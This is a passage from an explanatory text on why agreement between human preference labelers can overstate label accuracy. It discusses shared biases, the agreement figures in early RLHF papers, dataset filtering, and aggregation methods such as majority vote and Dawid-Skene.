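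If two labelers trusted every assertive response and marked no errors, they would agree 100% of the time but miss an error in about one response in four. The crowdworkers in the study would probably have passed a conventional quality check. In an earlier experiment from the same paper, crowdworkers rated a response written for a different prompt below the response it was paired with more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, which the researchers describe as good.

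The crowdworkers also shared a different error when judging the misplaced responses. They marked more factual errors in them, even though pairing a response with the wrong prompt doesn't make it less factual and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of what the prompt had requested. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression and then find faults to match it.

The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased, so those marks are an imperfect reference standard. Also, the crowdworkers marked errors, whereas preference labelers choose between responses. But a separate group scored the responses for overall quality, and those scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the responses sounded. It is unclear whether assertiveness raised the scores or better responses sounded more assertive.

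*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) refined this result by examining how often emphatic phrases and hedges appeared in human preference datasets. Labelers penalized hedges but did not reward emphasis. Emphatic phrases were slightly less common in the chosen texts (2.72%) than in the rejected ones (2.95%). A reward model showed a similar pattern, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

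*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive the wording was and how certain the model was internally, in the models it tested. A labeler who relied on tone would therefore learn almost nothing about how sure the model was, so penalizing hedges would not be a reliable way to catch wrong answers. Two labelers who both penalized hedges would make many of the same mistakes.

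In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to an AI system's messages. When they hedged all the wrong messages and no others, people's acceptance of wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones did not change significantly. In another condition, the system decided when to hedge, and 69% of its hedges were on wrong messages. Acceptance of the correct messages it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. None of the changes in that condition was statistically significant, but they are what one would expect if people were responding to the hedge rather than to the facts.

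Reward models also show this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested significantly preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers stated with some uncertainty. This is consistent with labelers penalizing hedges, though it doesn't prove that the bias came from the labels.

### Other reasons for shared error

Labelers can use length as a shortcut, just as they can use tone. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues preferred longer responses, up to the point where repetition became a problem. In OpenAI's 2019 project, labelers apparently treated copied text as a sign of accuracy. Anyone who sees the screen can use these shortcuts, so people working separately can easily adopt the same one.

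Labelers may also share a gap in their knowledge. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and two labelers who believe this will agree on the wrong response even if neither takes a shortcut. James warns that similar experts can agree closely while amplifying a shared bias. Recruiting labelers from one profession or country may therefore raise agreement without raising accuracy.

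Labelers on a project normally read the same instructions, which can lead them all to make the same mistake. Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores from crowdworkers who had first gone through a list of possible errors with scores from crowdworkers who hadn't. In almost every case, the first group's scores were more strongly related to the errors on the list. If a list left out factual accuracy, it could lead all the labelers to give accuracy too little weight, and they would probably agree more as a result.

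Discussion among labelers can have the same effect. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure, in which labelers train together with feedback, label some of the same items independently, calculate their agreement, and only then resolve their differences. If a team calculates agreement after resolving its differences, the figure mostly shows that the discussion ended in a consensus. Even the training can spread one person's interpretation to the whole team. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared how people and language models classify political texts. The three researchers who did the human labeling avoided discussing difficult cases because they were concerned that discussion would introduce shared interpretations that were not in the written rules. OpenAI's contractors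 for the Reddit summaries, in contrast, had a chat room and occasional video calls with the researchers.

Developers can also raise agreement through their choice of labelers. OpenAI kept the contractors who agreed with its researchers often enough. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers asked 15 people per language to rate how certain various sentences sounded. They kept the six whose ratings best matched their own, then chose three of those six by the time they had taken. Individual annotators then matched the category the group settled on 79% to 93% of the time, which the researchers call the annotators' accuracy. Selecting labelers this way makes sense when the researchers' judgment is the reference standard. But the remaining labelers agree so often partly because the researchers removed those who disagreed, and their agreement can't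 show that the researchers were right.

Tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, and James notes that this may inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons". Crowdworkers who paste an item into the same language model also tend to return the same answer.

### Agreement can stay the same while the labels change

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether the form of the question affects agreement. They took 720 items from a preference dataset published by Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Their annotators, 33 students on a graduate computer science course, labeled the items in two formats. In one, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses together and chose the better one, or neither. Two people labeled each item, and the same people used both formats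 at different times, with the items reshuffled.

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested developers' common assumption that direct comparison gives more reliable labels than separate ratings, and their figures suggest that the format made little difference. They converted each pair of ratings into a preference for whichever response had scored higher. Two annotators reached the same preference on 54% of items when they rated the responses separately and on 59% when they compared them directly. The kappas were 0.38 and 0.40, weighted so that a disagreement involving "neither" counted less.

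But the labels did change. When Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each annotator's ratings with her own direct choices, the preferences matched on only 60% of items. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, but on about 12% of items the annotator's preference reversed between formats. The items with the largest disagreements also differed between formats, and the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical.

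Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things that happen to be correlated, although a developer who looked only at kappa would conclude that the formats were interchangeable. Their agreement figures also don't show which format comes closer to what a developer wants. The instructions deliberately let annotators decide what "quality" meant, so more specific instructions might have produced more similar labels. Some of the changes in labels between formats may also be ordinary inconsistency, since the annotators did not repeat either format.

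The researchers also found that dropping the most disputed items from the direct comparisons raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.64, and they describe the filtered data as high quality. The filtered data is more consistent, but the filter keeps every item on which both annotators made the same mistake, as in the example of the 140 discarded items, so the rise in kappa does not measure how much accuracy improved.

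In one study, researchers had several small language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, each favor whichever response the model could better predict. The pairs of models they compared agreed strongly, with weighted kappas above 0.8 for all but one pair, which had a kappa of 0.75. Yet the models matched the human labels less well than the human annotators matched one another. If human preference is the standard, the models were less accurate than people even though they agreed with one another more.

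### What agreement is good for

Agreement still puts a useful upper limit on accuracy. If two labelers choose between two options, one of which is right, and agree on a fraction p of the items, their average accuracy can't exceed (1 + p)/2, however their errors are related. Labelers who agree on 60% of the items are at most 80% accurate on average. Labelers who are 95% accurate on average must agree on at least 90% of the items, so a vendor who claimed 95% accuracy for factual comparisons would have to be mistaken if its labelers agreed only 72.6% of the time.

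This argument applies only when both labels are supposed to match the same answer, so it doesn't carry over to matters of taste.

Low agreement can also be a sign that people understand the instructions differently. Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students, labeled texts from 14 political science studies and had 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models do the same with the same written rules. When they clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among the people and between the people and the models. The texts that divided the students also tended to divide the crowdworkers and the models. They interpret this as a sign that the texts or the rules are ambiguous, and recommend using disagreement between models to decide which texts people should review.

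That is a good way to find unclear cases, but it would miss rules that are clear but wrong. Nakamura and colleagues wrote their main rules from the descriptions in the published studies, with help from the language model GPT-5.5, and they acknowledge that they are not experts on all 14 studies. If they misunderstood a concept, the people and the models would all have applied the same misunderstanding, and the finding that models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another would still hold. However, when they repeated the analysis for three papers using the original, more detailed rules, their main findings held.

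In a later chapter, Artstein shows that a single overall agreement figure can also hide the effects of difficult items and of differences between labelers. He recommends studying the pattern of disagreement instead of only using the figure to accept or reject a labeling scheme. For a preference dataset, that could mean calculating agreement separately for factual questions and questions of style.

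Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe the standard agreement measures as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality dataset. High agreement isn't sufficient because labelers can make the same mistakes. It isn't necessary either, since a project that collects many labels per item can sometimes combine mediocre labels into a good answer.

In the procedure that Geiger and colleagues describe, labelers finish by resolving their disagreements, so they never discuss the items on which they all made the same mistake. An auditor who wants to find shared errors has to recheck some of the items on which labelers agreed. *Beyond Belief* did this on a small scale. Its two annotators disagreed on 18 of the 60 responses, and a third annotator graded twenty responses, including ten, unmarked, on which the first two had already agreed. Even if 15%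 of the agreed labels were wrong, as in the example with the misleading items, a random sample of ten would contain no errors about one time in five.

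## The agreement figures in the early papers, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, three papers from OpenAI and one from Anthropic published agreement figures for the preference labels that trained their models. Researchers still cite some of these figures to show what is normal for human labelers. Most lie between 60% and 80%, but some measure how often labelers agreed with the researchers who wrote the instructions, and others measure how often labelers agreed with one another. In the 2019 project, labelers also chose among four responses instead of two.

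The OpenAI figures come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Stiennon and colleagues, and Ouyang and colleagues. The Anthropic figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

The papers give these figures as percentages. The last column of the table applies the same chance correction as kappa to those percentages.

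| Project | Groups compared | Items | Excluded answers | Chance level | Agreement | Chance-corrected (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, story continuations | Researchers with each other | Four continuations from the starting model | None reported | 25% | 62 ± 5% | 0.49 |
| 2019, story continuations | Researchers with labelers | As above | None reported | 25% | 44 ± 5% | 0.25 |
| 2019, story continuations | Labelers with each other | As above | None reported | 25% | 38 ± 2% | 0.17 |
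| 2019, Reddit summaries | Researchers with each other | Four summaries from the starting model | None reported | 25% | 61 ± 5% | 0.48 |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | Researchers with labelers | As above | None reported | 25% | 38 ± 5% | 0.17 |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | Labelers with each other | As above | None reported | 25% | 46 ± 2% | 0.28 |
| 2020, Reddit summaries | Researchers with labelers | Pairs from one 1.3-billion-parameter model | Indifferent answers | 50% | 77 ± 2% | 0.54 |
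| 2020, Reddit summaries | Researchers with each other | As above | Indifferent answers | 50% | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |
| 2020, Reddit summaries | Researchers with labelers | Reward model's training data (estimate) | Indifferent answers | 50% | 73 ± 3% | 0.46 |
| 2020, Reddit summaries | Labelers with each other | Reward model's training data | Not stated | 50% | 72% | 0.44 |
| 2022, OpenAI assistant | Training labelers with each other | Assistant responses | Not stated | 50% | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
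| 2022, OpenAI assistant | Held-out labelers with each other | Assistant responses | Not stated | 50% | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.55 |
| 2022, Anthropic assistant | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 320 pairs from the test data | Weakest preferences | 50% | About 63% | 0.26 |

The margins of error aren't all comparable either. Stiennon and colleagues give one standard error, while Ouyang and colleagues describe their error bars as 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data. The 73% agreement among researchers reported in 2020 would have a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 81%.

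### Choosing among four responses in 2019

OpenAI measured agreement on two tasks in 2019. In one, labelers read an excerpt from a book and picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. In the other, they picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. To check the labels, OpenAI sampled 100 queries that five labelers had already answered and had two researchers answer each one.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives two different sets of figures for how often the labelers agreed with the researchers. The main text gives 38% for continuations and 46% for summaries. An appendix lists those numbers as the labelers' agreement with one another, and gives 44% for continuations and 38% for summaries as their agreement with the researchers. The appendix is probably right, because it is more detailed and includes a margin of error for each comparison. Whichever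 set is right, chance-corrected agreement between researchers and labelers was between 0.17 and 0.28, well below the researchers' agreement with each other.

Scale AI's quality checks may have contributed to this gap. The company trained a few trusted labelers, then tested its freelancers on items where several of those labelers agreed. It only sometimes checked the work against the researchers' own labels. If the trusted labelers shared a misunderstanding, the expected answers could reflect it, and a freelancer who understood the task as the researchers did could fail the test. Labeling also continued while the model was training, so some of a poor worker's labels might have been used to train the reward model before Scale identified the problem.

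The labelers' preferences were not what the researchers had intended. They preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time, and they preferred the first three sentences of the post, copied unchanged, to the human-written summary 97% of the time. Three labelers judged each comparison and the majority decided, so a single careless labeler could not have produced these results.

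The researchers also thought the question itself was hard to answer consistently. When all four summaries have different flaws, a labeler has to decide which flaw matters least, and the researchers found this difficult themselves. They suggested asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary instead, because two people who name different problems might still agree that both are real.

### How OpenAI brought labelers closer to its researchers in 2020

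Stiennon and colleagues set out to close this gap. They first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers, and discussed their disagreements with them. Then they wrote instructions for a larger group and managed it as follows:

1. New labelers took paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. This training also served as the test of speed and agreement that labelers had to pass.
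2. During the main work, about 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the answers as a rough measure of quality and showed labelers some of the cases on which they had disagreed.
3. The researchers occasionally labeled comparisons themselves to measure how often each labeler matched them, and they dismissed the weakest labelers over the course of the project.

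The researchers also checked for *labeler drift*, a gradual change in the criteria people use. Most batches included some comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from an early model. If labelers had begun to favor one source more often than before, that would probably have meant their criteria had changed. The rate stayed about the same throughout. However, it would also have stayed steady if a labeler consistently rewarded the wrong quality, or if changes in criteria canceled each other out across different posts.

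With this process, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on pairs of summaries from one model, the subset that the researchers had labeled most. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on the same subset. The four-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points if the two estimates are independent, so it may be due to chance.

Both percentages exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which probably raises them. Suppose one comparison in five was excluded, and the two people would have agreed on half of those if forced to choose. Including those comparisons would lower the 77% to about 72%.

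Stiennon and colleagues estimate that the labels used to train the reward model agreed with the researchers' labels 73% of the time, averaged over labelers and weighted by how much work each had done. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. A project could therefore publish a much higher figure just by measuring agreement on easier pairs.

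Chance-corrected agreement between researchers and labelers rose from about 0.17–0.28 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020. Some of this increase could be because they chose between two responses instead of four. Suppose Ana and Ben can both tell that two of four summaries are good and two are bad, but choose at random between summaries of the same quality. If they each pick the best of the four, they agree 50% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement is 0.33. If they compare random pairs drawn from the same four, they agree 83% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement is 0.67.

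But the researchers went through the same change of format, and their agreement with one another fell only slightly, from 0.48 or 0.49 to 0.46. So the labelers probably did come to agree more with the researchers. Because OpenAI changed its hiring, training, feedback and collection schedule together, the figures don't show which change helped most. Some of the rise may come from dismissing labelers who disagreed with the researchers.

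Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement rates did not improve the reward model, and that including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them.

### Why the researchers agreed 95% of the time after discussion

The researchers' agreement rose from the usual 73% to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. One reason may be that people overlook things. For example, a researcher reading the beach post might miss that this was the man's first date. If a colleague pointed it out, both might prefer the summary that mentioned it. They could also settle how much a missing detail should count against a longer summary. Discussion can resolve such differences, so the 73% figure probably doesn't reflect fixed differences in taste alone.

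But one researcher may also have deferred to the other. If the one who deferred had been right, the discussion would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one, and agreement would still have gone up. So the 95% agreement is not independent evidence that the labels are correct.

A better test would be to have a third researcher, who had not heard the discussion, label the same comparisons. The first two could also label new comparisons separately. If they agreed more often on those than they had before the discussion, it would have given them common criteria rather than just common answers, though the criteria might still be wrong.

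### Two ways of choosing labelers in 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT project covered a much wider range of prompts than the summary projects, including some on sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues therefore screened candidates on four criteria:

- how often the candidate and the researchers flagged the same text as sensitive;
- how often the candidate's rankings of responses matched the researchers' rankings;
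- how well the candidate wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7;
- which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about.

The researchers used flexible cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two and a score of 6 on the third, and made the final selection subjectively. They then hired a second, held-out group from the same vendors. This group did not take the screening test and produced no training data.

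The unscreened labelers agreed with one another more often than the screened ones (77.3% compared with 72.6%). That is surprising if screening is supposed to make labelers more consistent, and the difference is too large to be mostly sampling error. The unscreened labelers may have had easier comparisons. The fourth criterion may also have brought more varied people into the screened group, since the researchers wanted a team that could collectively judge sensitive speech about many groups. We can't tell from the published rates which explanation is right or which labelers produced better labels.

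Ouyang and colleagues call their agreement rates "quite high" and compare them with the 73% agreement between researchers in a 2020 project. The 72% agreement between labelers in that project is a closer comparison. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about as often, even though their prompts were much more varied. However, neither InstructGPT percentage measures agreement with the researchers.

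A further experiment tested whether the labelers shared criteria. The researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the labelers whose labels they were trained on. So most of what the models learned carried over to other labelers on the same team. That would include any mistake the labelers shared, such as giving too much credit for hedging.

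The labelers were usually judging responses to other people's requests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler reading only the prompt may misunderstand what the user wanted. If the wording misleads all the labelers in the same way, they will agree on labels that the user would disagree with.

Anthropic selected its labelers mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not by how often they agreed with the researchers. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its responses. They began with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific, who had supplied about 80% of the data, and continued working with the ones they selected. They also hired people through Upwork and vetted them in a similar way.

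Bai and colleagues measured that agreement afterward and found it was about 63%, which they called poor. They used about 320 examples, which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 68%, so sampling error can't account for the whole difference from OpenAI's 77%. But the researchers suspected these examples were unusually difficult, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

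The 63% agreement also doesn't mean that 63% of the labels were correct. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because they expected varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" to be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. A crowdworker who disagreed with a researcher about tone might have been doing exactly what she was asked to do, though the same disagreement would have counted against her under OpenAI's procedure for the Reddit summaries.

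Bai and colleagues remark that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, even though the instructions said that lying wasn't helpful and told them to reward only honest responses. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, but anyone could have discovered a dead link by clicking on it. The researchers don't give a rate for this mistake, but because crowdworkers shared it, agreement between them would not reveal it.

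The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers' labels. This is possible because a model trained on many people's labels can partly average out their individual mistakes. If the researchers and 80% of crowdworkers prefer response A, a crowdworker picked at random will agree with the researchers 80% of the time, but a model that has learned the majority's preference will always agree with them. The model can't average out a mistake that most crowdworkers share.

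### What the early figures established

Together, the 2019 and 2020 figures are good evidence that researchers can get hired labelers to share their criteria. By 2020, OpenAI's labelers agreed with its researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The 2019 project shows that writing instructions and hiring a vendor isn't always enough to achieve this.

The figures don't show that either group was right, since the training could also pass on the researchers' mistakes. Even on pairs with a definite right answer, two researchers who agreed 73% of the time would be at most 86.5% accurate on average, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree.

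The people who wrote the Reddit posts could have provided an outside check on the labels by judging whether each summary conveyed what they meant. They had also written the human summaries in the dataset. Labelers preferred the summaries from OpenAI's larger trained model to these about 65% of the time, after the researchers controlled for length. The model may have summarized the posts better than their writers did, or the labelers may have cared about different things from the writers. Higher agreement between labelers and researchers would not show which explanation is correct.

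### What developers have disclosed since 2025

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) lists data labor, which includes the people who label data, among the areas where most AI developers persistently lacked transparency. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and they averaged 40 out of 100. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes this as a significant decline from the year before. Some of the decline may be due to the new edition raising the standard for several indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average doesn't show how many companies publish error rates for their labels.

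*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA, labeled by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Labelers on the science, coding and multilingual items also needed, for example, a relevant degree, software engineering experience or fluency in the language. All labelers had to justify their choices briefly and were not allowed to use language models. The published kappa is 0.890, far above the chance-corrected figures from 2019 to 2022.

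But Wang and colleagues calculated this kappa after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five people labeled each item on a scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". The researchers kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the item if even those were too far apart. They also dropped any item that someone had marked as having no valid response. They credit the high kappa partly to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

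Filtering of this kind can produce high agreement even when the labels are random. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three of them will always make the same choice, so a researcher who keeps three matching labels will find 100% agreement. The effect is weaker in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which had six grades of preference and sometimes only three labelers per item. Its labelers were also presumably not guessing. Still, its kappa describes only the labels kept after filtering, so it doesn't measure the reliability of an ordinary label.

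The kappa also gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones. Two labelers who slightly prefer opposite responses are only two points apart on the scale, so the item can stay in the dataset. When such labels average to a tie, Wang and colleagues exclude the item from reward model training.

*HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series, is more informative on this point because it reports agreement both before and after work to improve quality. Its labelers rated each response separately instead of choosing between two. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after improvements that included keeping only the three most similar ratings of up to five. The final figure therefore doesn't describe the original ratings, and readers can't tell from these two figures how much of the rise came from better labeling and how much from discarding ratings.

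When researchers count all the labels, agreement can still be close to that in the early papers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labeled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, or 0.428 after correcting for chance. Agreement was higher on law and regulation (0.503) than on the arts (0.348), perhaps because questions about law more often have answers that people can check.

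A model trained on the labels could exceed 71.4%, which that paper calls a practical upper bound for any such model. Suppose 80% of experts would prefer the same one of two reports. Two experts chosen at random agree 68% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular report matches a randomly chosen expert 80% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 reward model may have outdone individual crowdworkers for the same reason. Developers who treat agreement between labelers as an upper bound may stop looking for a model's mistakes too early.

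Later papers also sometimes combine the early figures without saying who agreed with whom. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement between its human annotators on 300 samples. It compares this with a usual range of 60% to 75%, citing both Bai and Ouyang. But Bai's figure is for agreement between Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers, while Ouyang's figures are for agreement among OpenAI's labelers. The 77.3% agreement among OpenAI's held-out labelers is also above that range.

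Low agreement wouldn't necessarily be a problem for some newer datasets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and asked them to follow their own opinions instead of an external set of criteria. Two participants who disagree may both have labeled their own preferences correctly. Removing the less popular answers to raise agreement would discard data the project set out to collect.

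*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for testing when a model should use what it remembers about a person's preferences, is unusually explicit about what its figures mean. Its checks concern test items, not training labels. In one check, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0, which can happen when one answer is rare. The paper explains this and cautions that its rates describe a revised sample and do not establish that the original 1,227 pairs were correct.

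## Estimating accuracy from repeated labels without an answer key

Developers who collect several labels per item usually combine them by majority vote. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) calls this the simplest method and a widely used one. Harvey and colleagues note that teams often treat the winning label as a "silver label", a substitute for ground truth.

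Suppose Ana, Ben and a third labeler, Carla, each choose the right response with probability a, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability a³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3a²(1 − a). Adding these gives:

accuracy of the majority = 3a² − 2a³

If three labelers make independent errors and each is 80% accurate, their majority vote is 89.6% accurate. If each is 60% accurate, the majority vote is only 64.8% accurate. If each is 40% accurate, it is 35.2% accurate, which is worse than a single labeler.

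Voting helps much less when labelers make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with 200 misleading items among 1,000, a majority vote of three labelers would be right on 99.3% of the ordinary items but only 10.4% of the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy would be 81.5%, barely better than a single labeler's 80%.

### What three labels added in OpenAI's 2020 project

Stiennon and colleagues tried voting on the part of their training data that had enough shared comparisons. A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label among three agreed with them 77% of the time. (The 77% in the table above is a separate figure, for single labelers.)

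Independent errors can explain this rise. The labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, which would make each of them about 83% accurate if they were equally accurate and their errors were independent. The majority of three would then be right about 92.5% of the time. If a researcher is also 83% accurate, she agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168 ≈ 0.78

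Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%, close to the predicted 78%. They did not make this prediction themselves; it is calculated here from the published percentages.

The same agreement rates could arise without any labeling mistakes, so they don't establish that the labels were 83% accurate. Suppose that on every comparison 83% of people prefer one summary and 17% prefer the other, and that everyone labels according to their own preference. Two people drawn at random would agree 72% of the time. The majority of three would choose the more popular summary 92.5% of the time and agree with a randomly drawn researcher 78% of the time. These predictions are the same as those from assuming 83% accuracy.

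This is a plausible reading of preference data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the standard setup for reward models as one in which each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population.

The figures are also consistent with labels that are much less than 83% accurate. Suppose that each comparison does have a right answer, but in one of every five, the summary that 83% of people choose is wrong. The agreement rates would stay the same, but a single label would be about 70% accurate and the majority label about 75%. Comparing the labels with the researchers' own wouldn't reveal the problem, because the researchers are as likely as the labelers to choose the popular wrong answer.

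The rise to 77% counts against the explanation that everyone agreed on 44% of the comparisons and tossed a coin on the rest. In that case, two people would agree 72% of the time, as they did, but the majority of three would also agree with a researcher only 72% of the time. So the disagreements probably weren't all coin tosses between equally good summaries. On at least some comparisons, people leaned toward the same answer, and a majority vote picked that answer more often than a single person would.

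### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives every labeler the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, published a way to estimate how much weight each labeler deserves. They were interested in patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different answers, and nobody knows the true one.

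The model assumes that each item has a true label that nobody observes, and that each possible label is the true one at some rate. Each labeler has an *error table*, which gives her probability of choosing each label given each possible true label. The model also assumes that labelers' errors are independent given the true label.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example in which three annotators sort an item into one of two categories. Category 1 is the true category for 20% of items, and the annotators have these error tables:

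| Annotator | Chooses category 1 when it is true | Chooses category 1 when category 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% |
| Second | 65% | 30% |
| Third | 90% | 20% |

The first two annotators choose category 1, and the third chooses category 2. To find the probability of each true category, the analyst multiplies its rate by the probability of each annotator's choice:

category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

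category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Category 2 accounts for 89% of the total, so the model assigns category 2 despite the majority vote. The first two annotators often choose category 1 by mistake, while the third rarely misses category 1 when it is correct.

A labeler whose choice doesn't depend on the true category has no effect on the result, because her probabilities cancel. If the categories for preference labels are "the longer response is better" and "the shorter response is better", a labeler who always picks the longer response has no influence. But if most labelers share that habit to some degree, the model could overestimate their accuracy.

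In practice the analyst has neither the error tables nor the true labels. The *expectation-maximization* (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at one or the other, then alternates between filling in the tables by counting against the estimated labels and using the tables to calculate the probable true labels as above.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label ten pairs of responses, with the two responses in each pair shown in random order as A and B. Because the order is random, each person's error table can be simplified to a single accuracy that applies whether the correct label is A or B.

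| Items | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A | A | A |
| 5 | B | A | A |
| 6 and 7 | B | A | B |
| 8 to 10 | B | B | A |

1. The analyst starts with the majority vote, which is A for items 1 to 5 and B for the rest.
2. She counts how often each labeler matches it. Ana matches on nine items, Ben on eight and Carla on seven, so their estimated accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.
3. She uses these to recalculate the probability of each true label. On item 5, if A is right, then Ana is wrong and the others are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. If B is right, the probability is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. The majority's choice now has a probability of only 51%. It has 99% on items 1 to 4, 84% on items 6 and 7, and 94% on items 8 to 10.
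4. She counts again, using the probabilities as fractions of a correct answer. For item 5, Ana gets 0.49 of a correct answer, and Ben and Carla get 0.51 each. The new estimates are 89% for Ana, 76% for Ben and 63% for Carla.

When the analyst recalculates item 5 with the new estimates, the probability of A falls to 39%, so Ana's label now outweighs the two that disagreed with it. The estimates favor Ana because she agreed with Ben on seven items and with Carla on six, while Ben and Carla agreed with each other on only five, as often as they would by guessing. If the three make errors independently, the simplest explanation is that Ben and Carla are somewhat accurate and Ana is very accurate.

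With more rounds, the estimate for Ana rises to 100%, and the estimates for Ben and Carla move to 70% and 60%, their rates of agreement with her. Ten items are too few to show that Ana never makes a mistake. The method needs many shared items, and most preference datasets have few or none.

The method also needs at least three labelers in this simplified form, because two labelers give only one agreement rate, which can't determine two separate accuracies. Even with three, the analyst can't rule out a reversed answer key from the labels alone, and has to either assume that labelers mostly do better than chance or supply some known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) supplied known answers by using 400 human gold labels to initialize a Dawid-Skene model whose two annotators were language models.

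Later models drop the assumption that all items are equally difficult. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes one of these, GLAD, which gives each labeler an ability α and each item an easiness β:

probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

Every labeler is close to 50% accurate on an item with an easiness near zero. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add terms for guessing and for how sharply an item separates good labelers from bad ones. They describe the resulting model as a way to infer "consensus categories", a fair name for what these models estimate.

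A misleading item, which labelers get right only 20% of the time, would need a negative easiness in GLAD. But an item with an easiness of −2 and true label A produces the same labels as one with an easiness of 2 and true label B. The analyst can't tell them apart without outside information, and will normally choose the second, in which the labelers are right.

### When the model meets a difference in taste

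*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to preference labels. Its method alternates between estimating each labeler's reliability and estimating a hidden true preference for each comparison, then gives more reliable labels more weight when training the language model. The method is intended for datasets with considerable disagreement, "especially for controversial or subjective topics".

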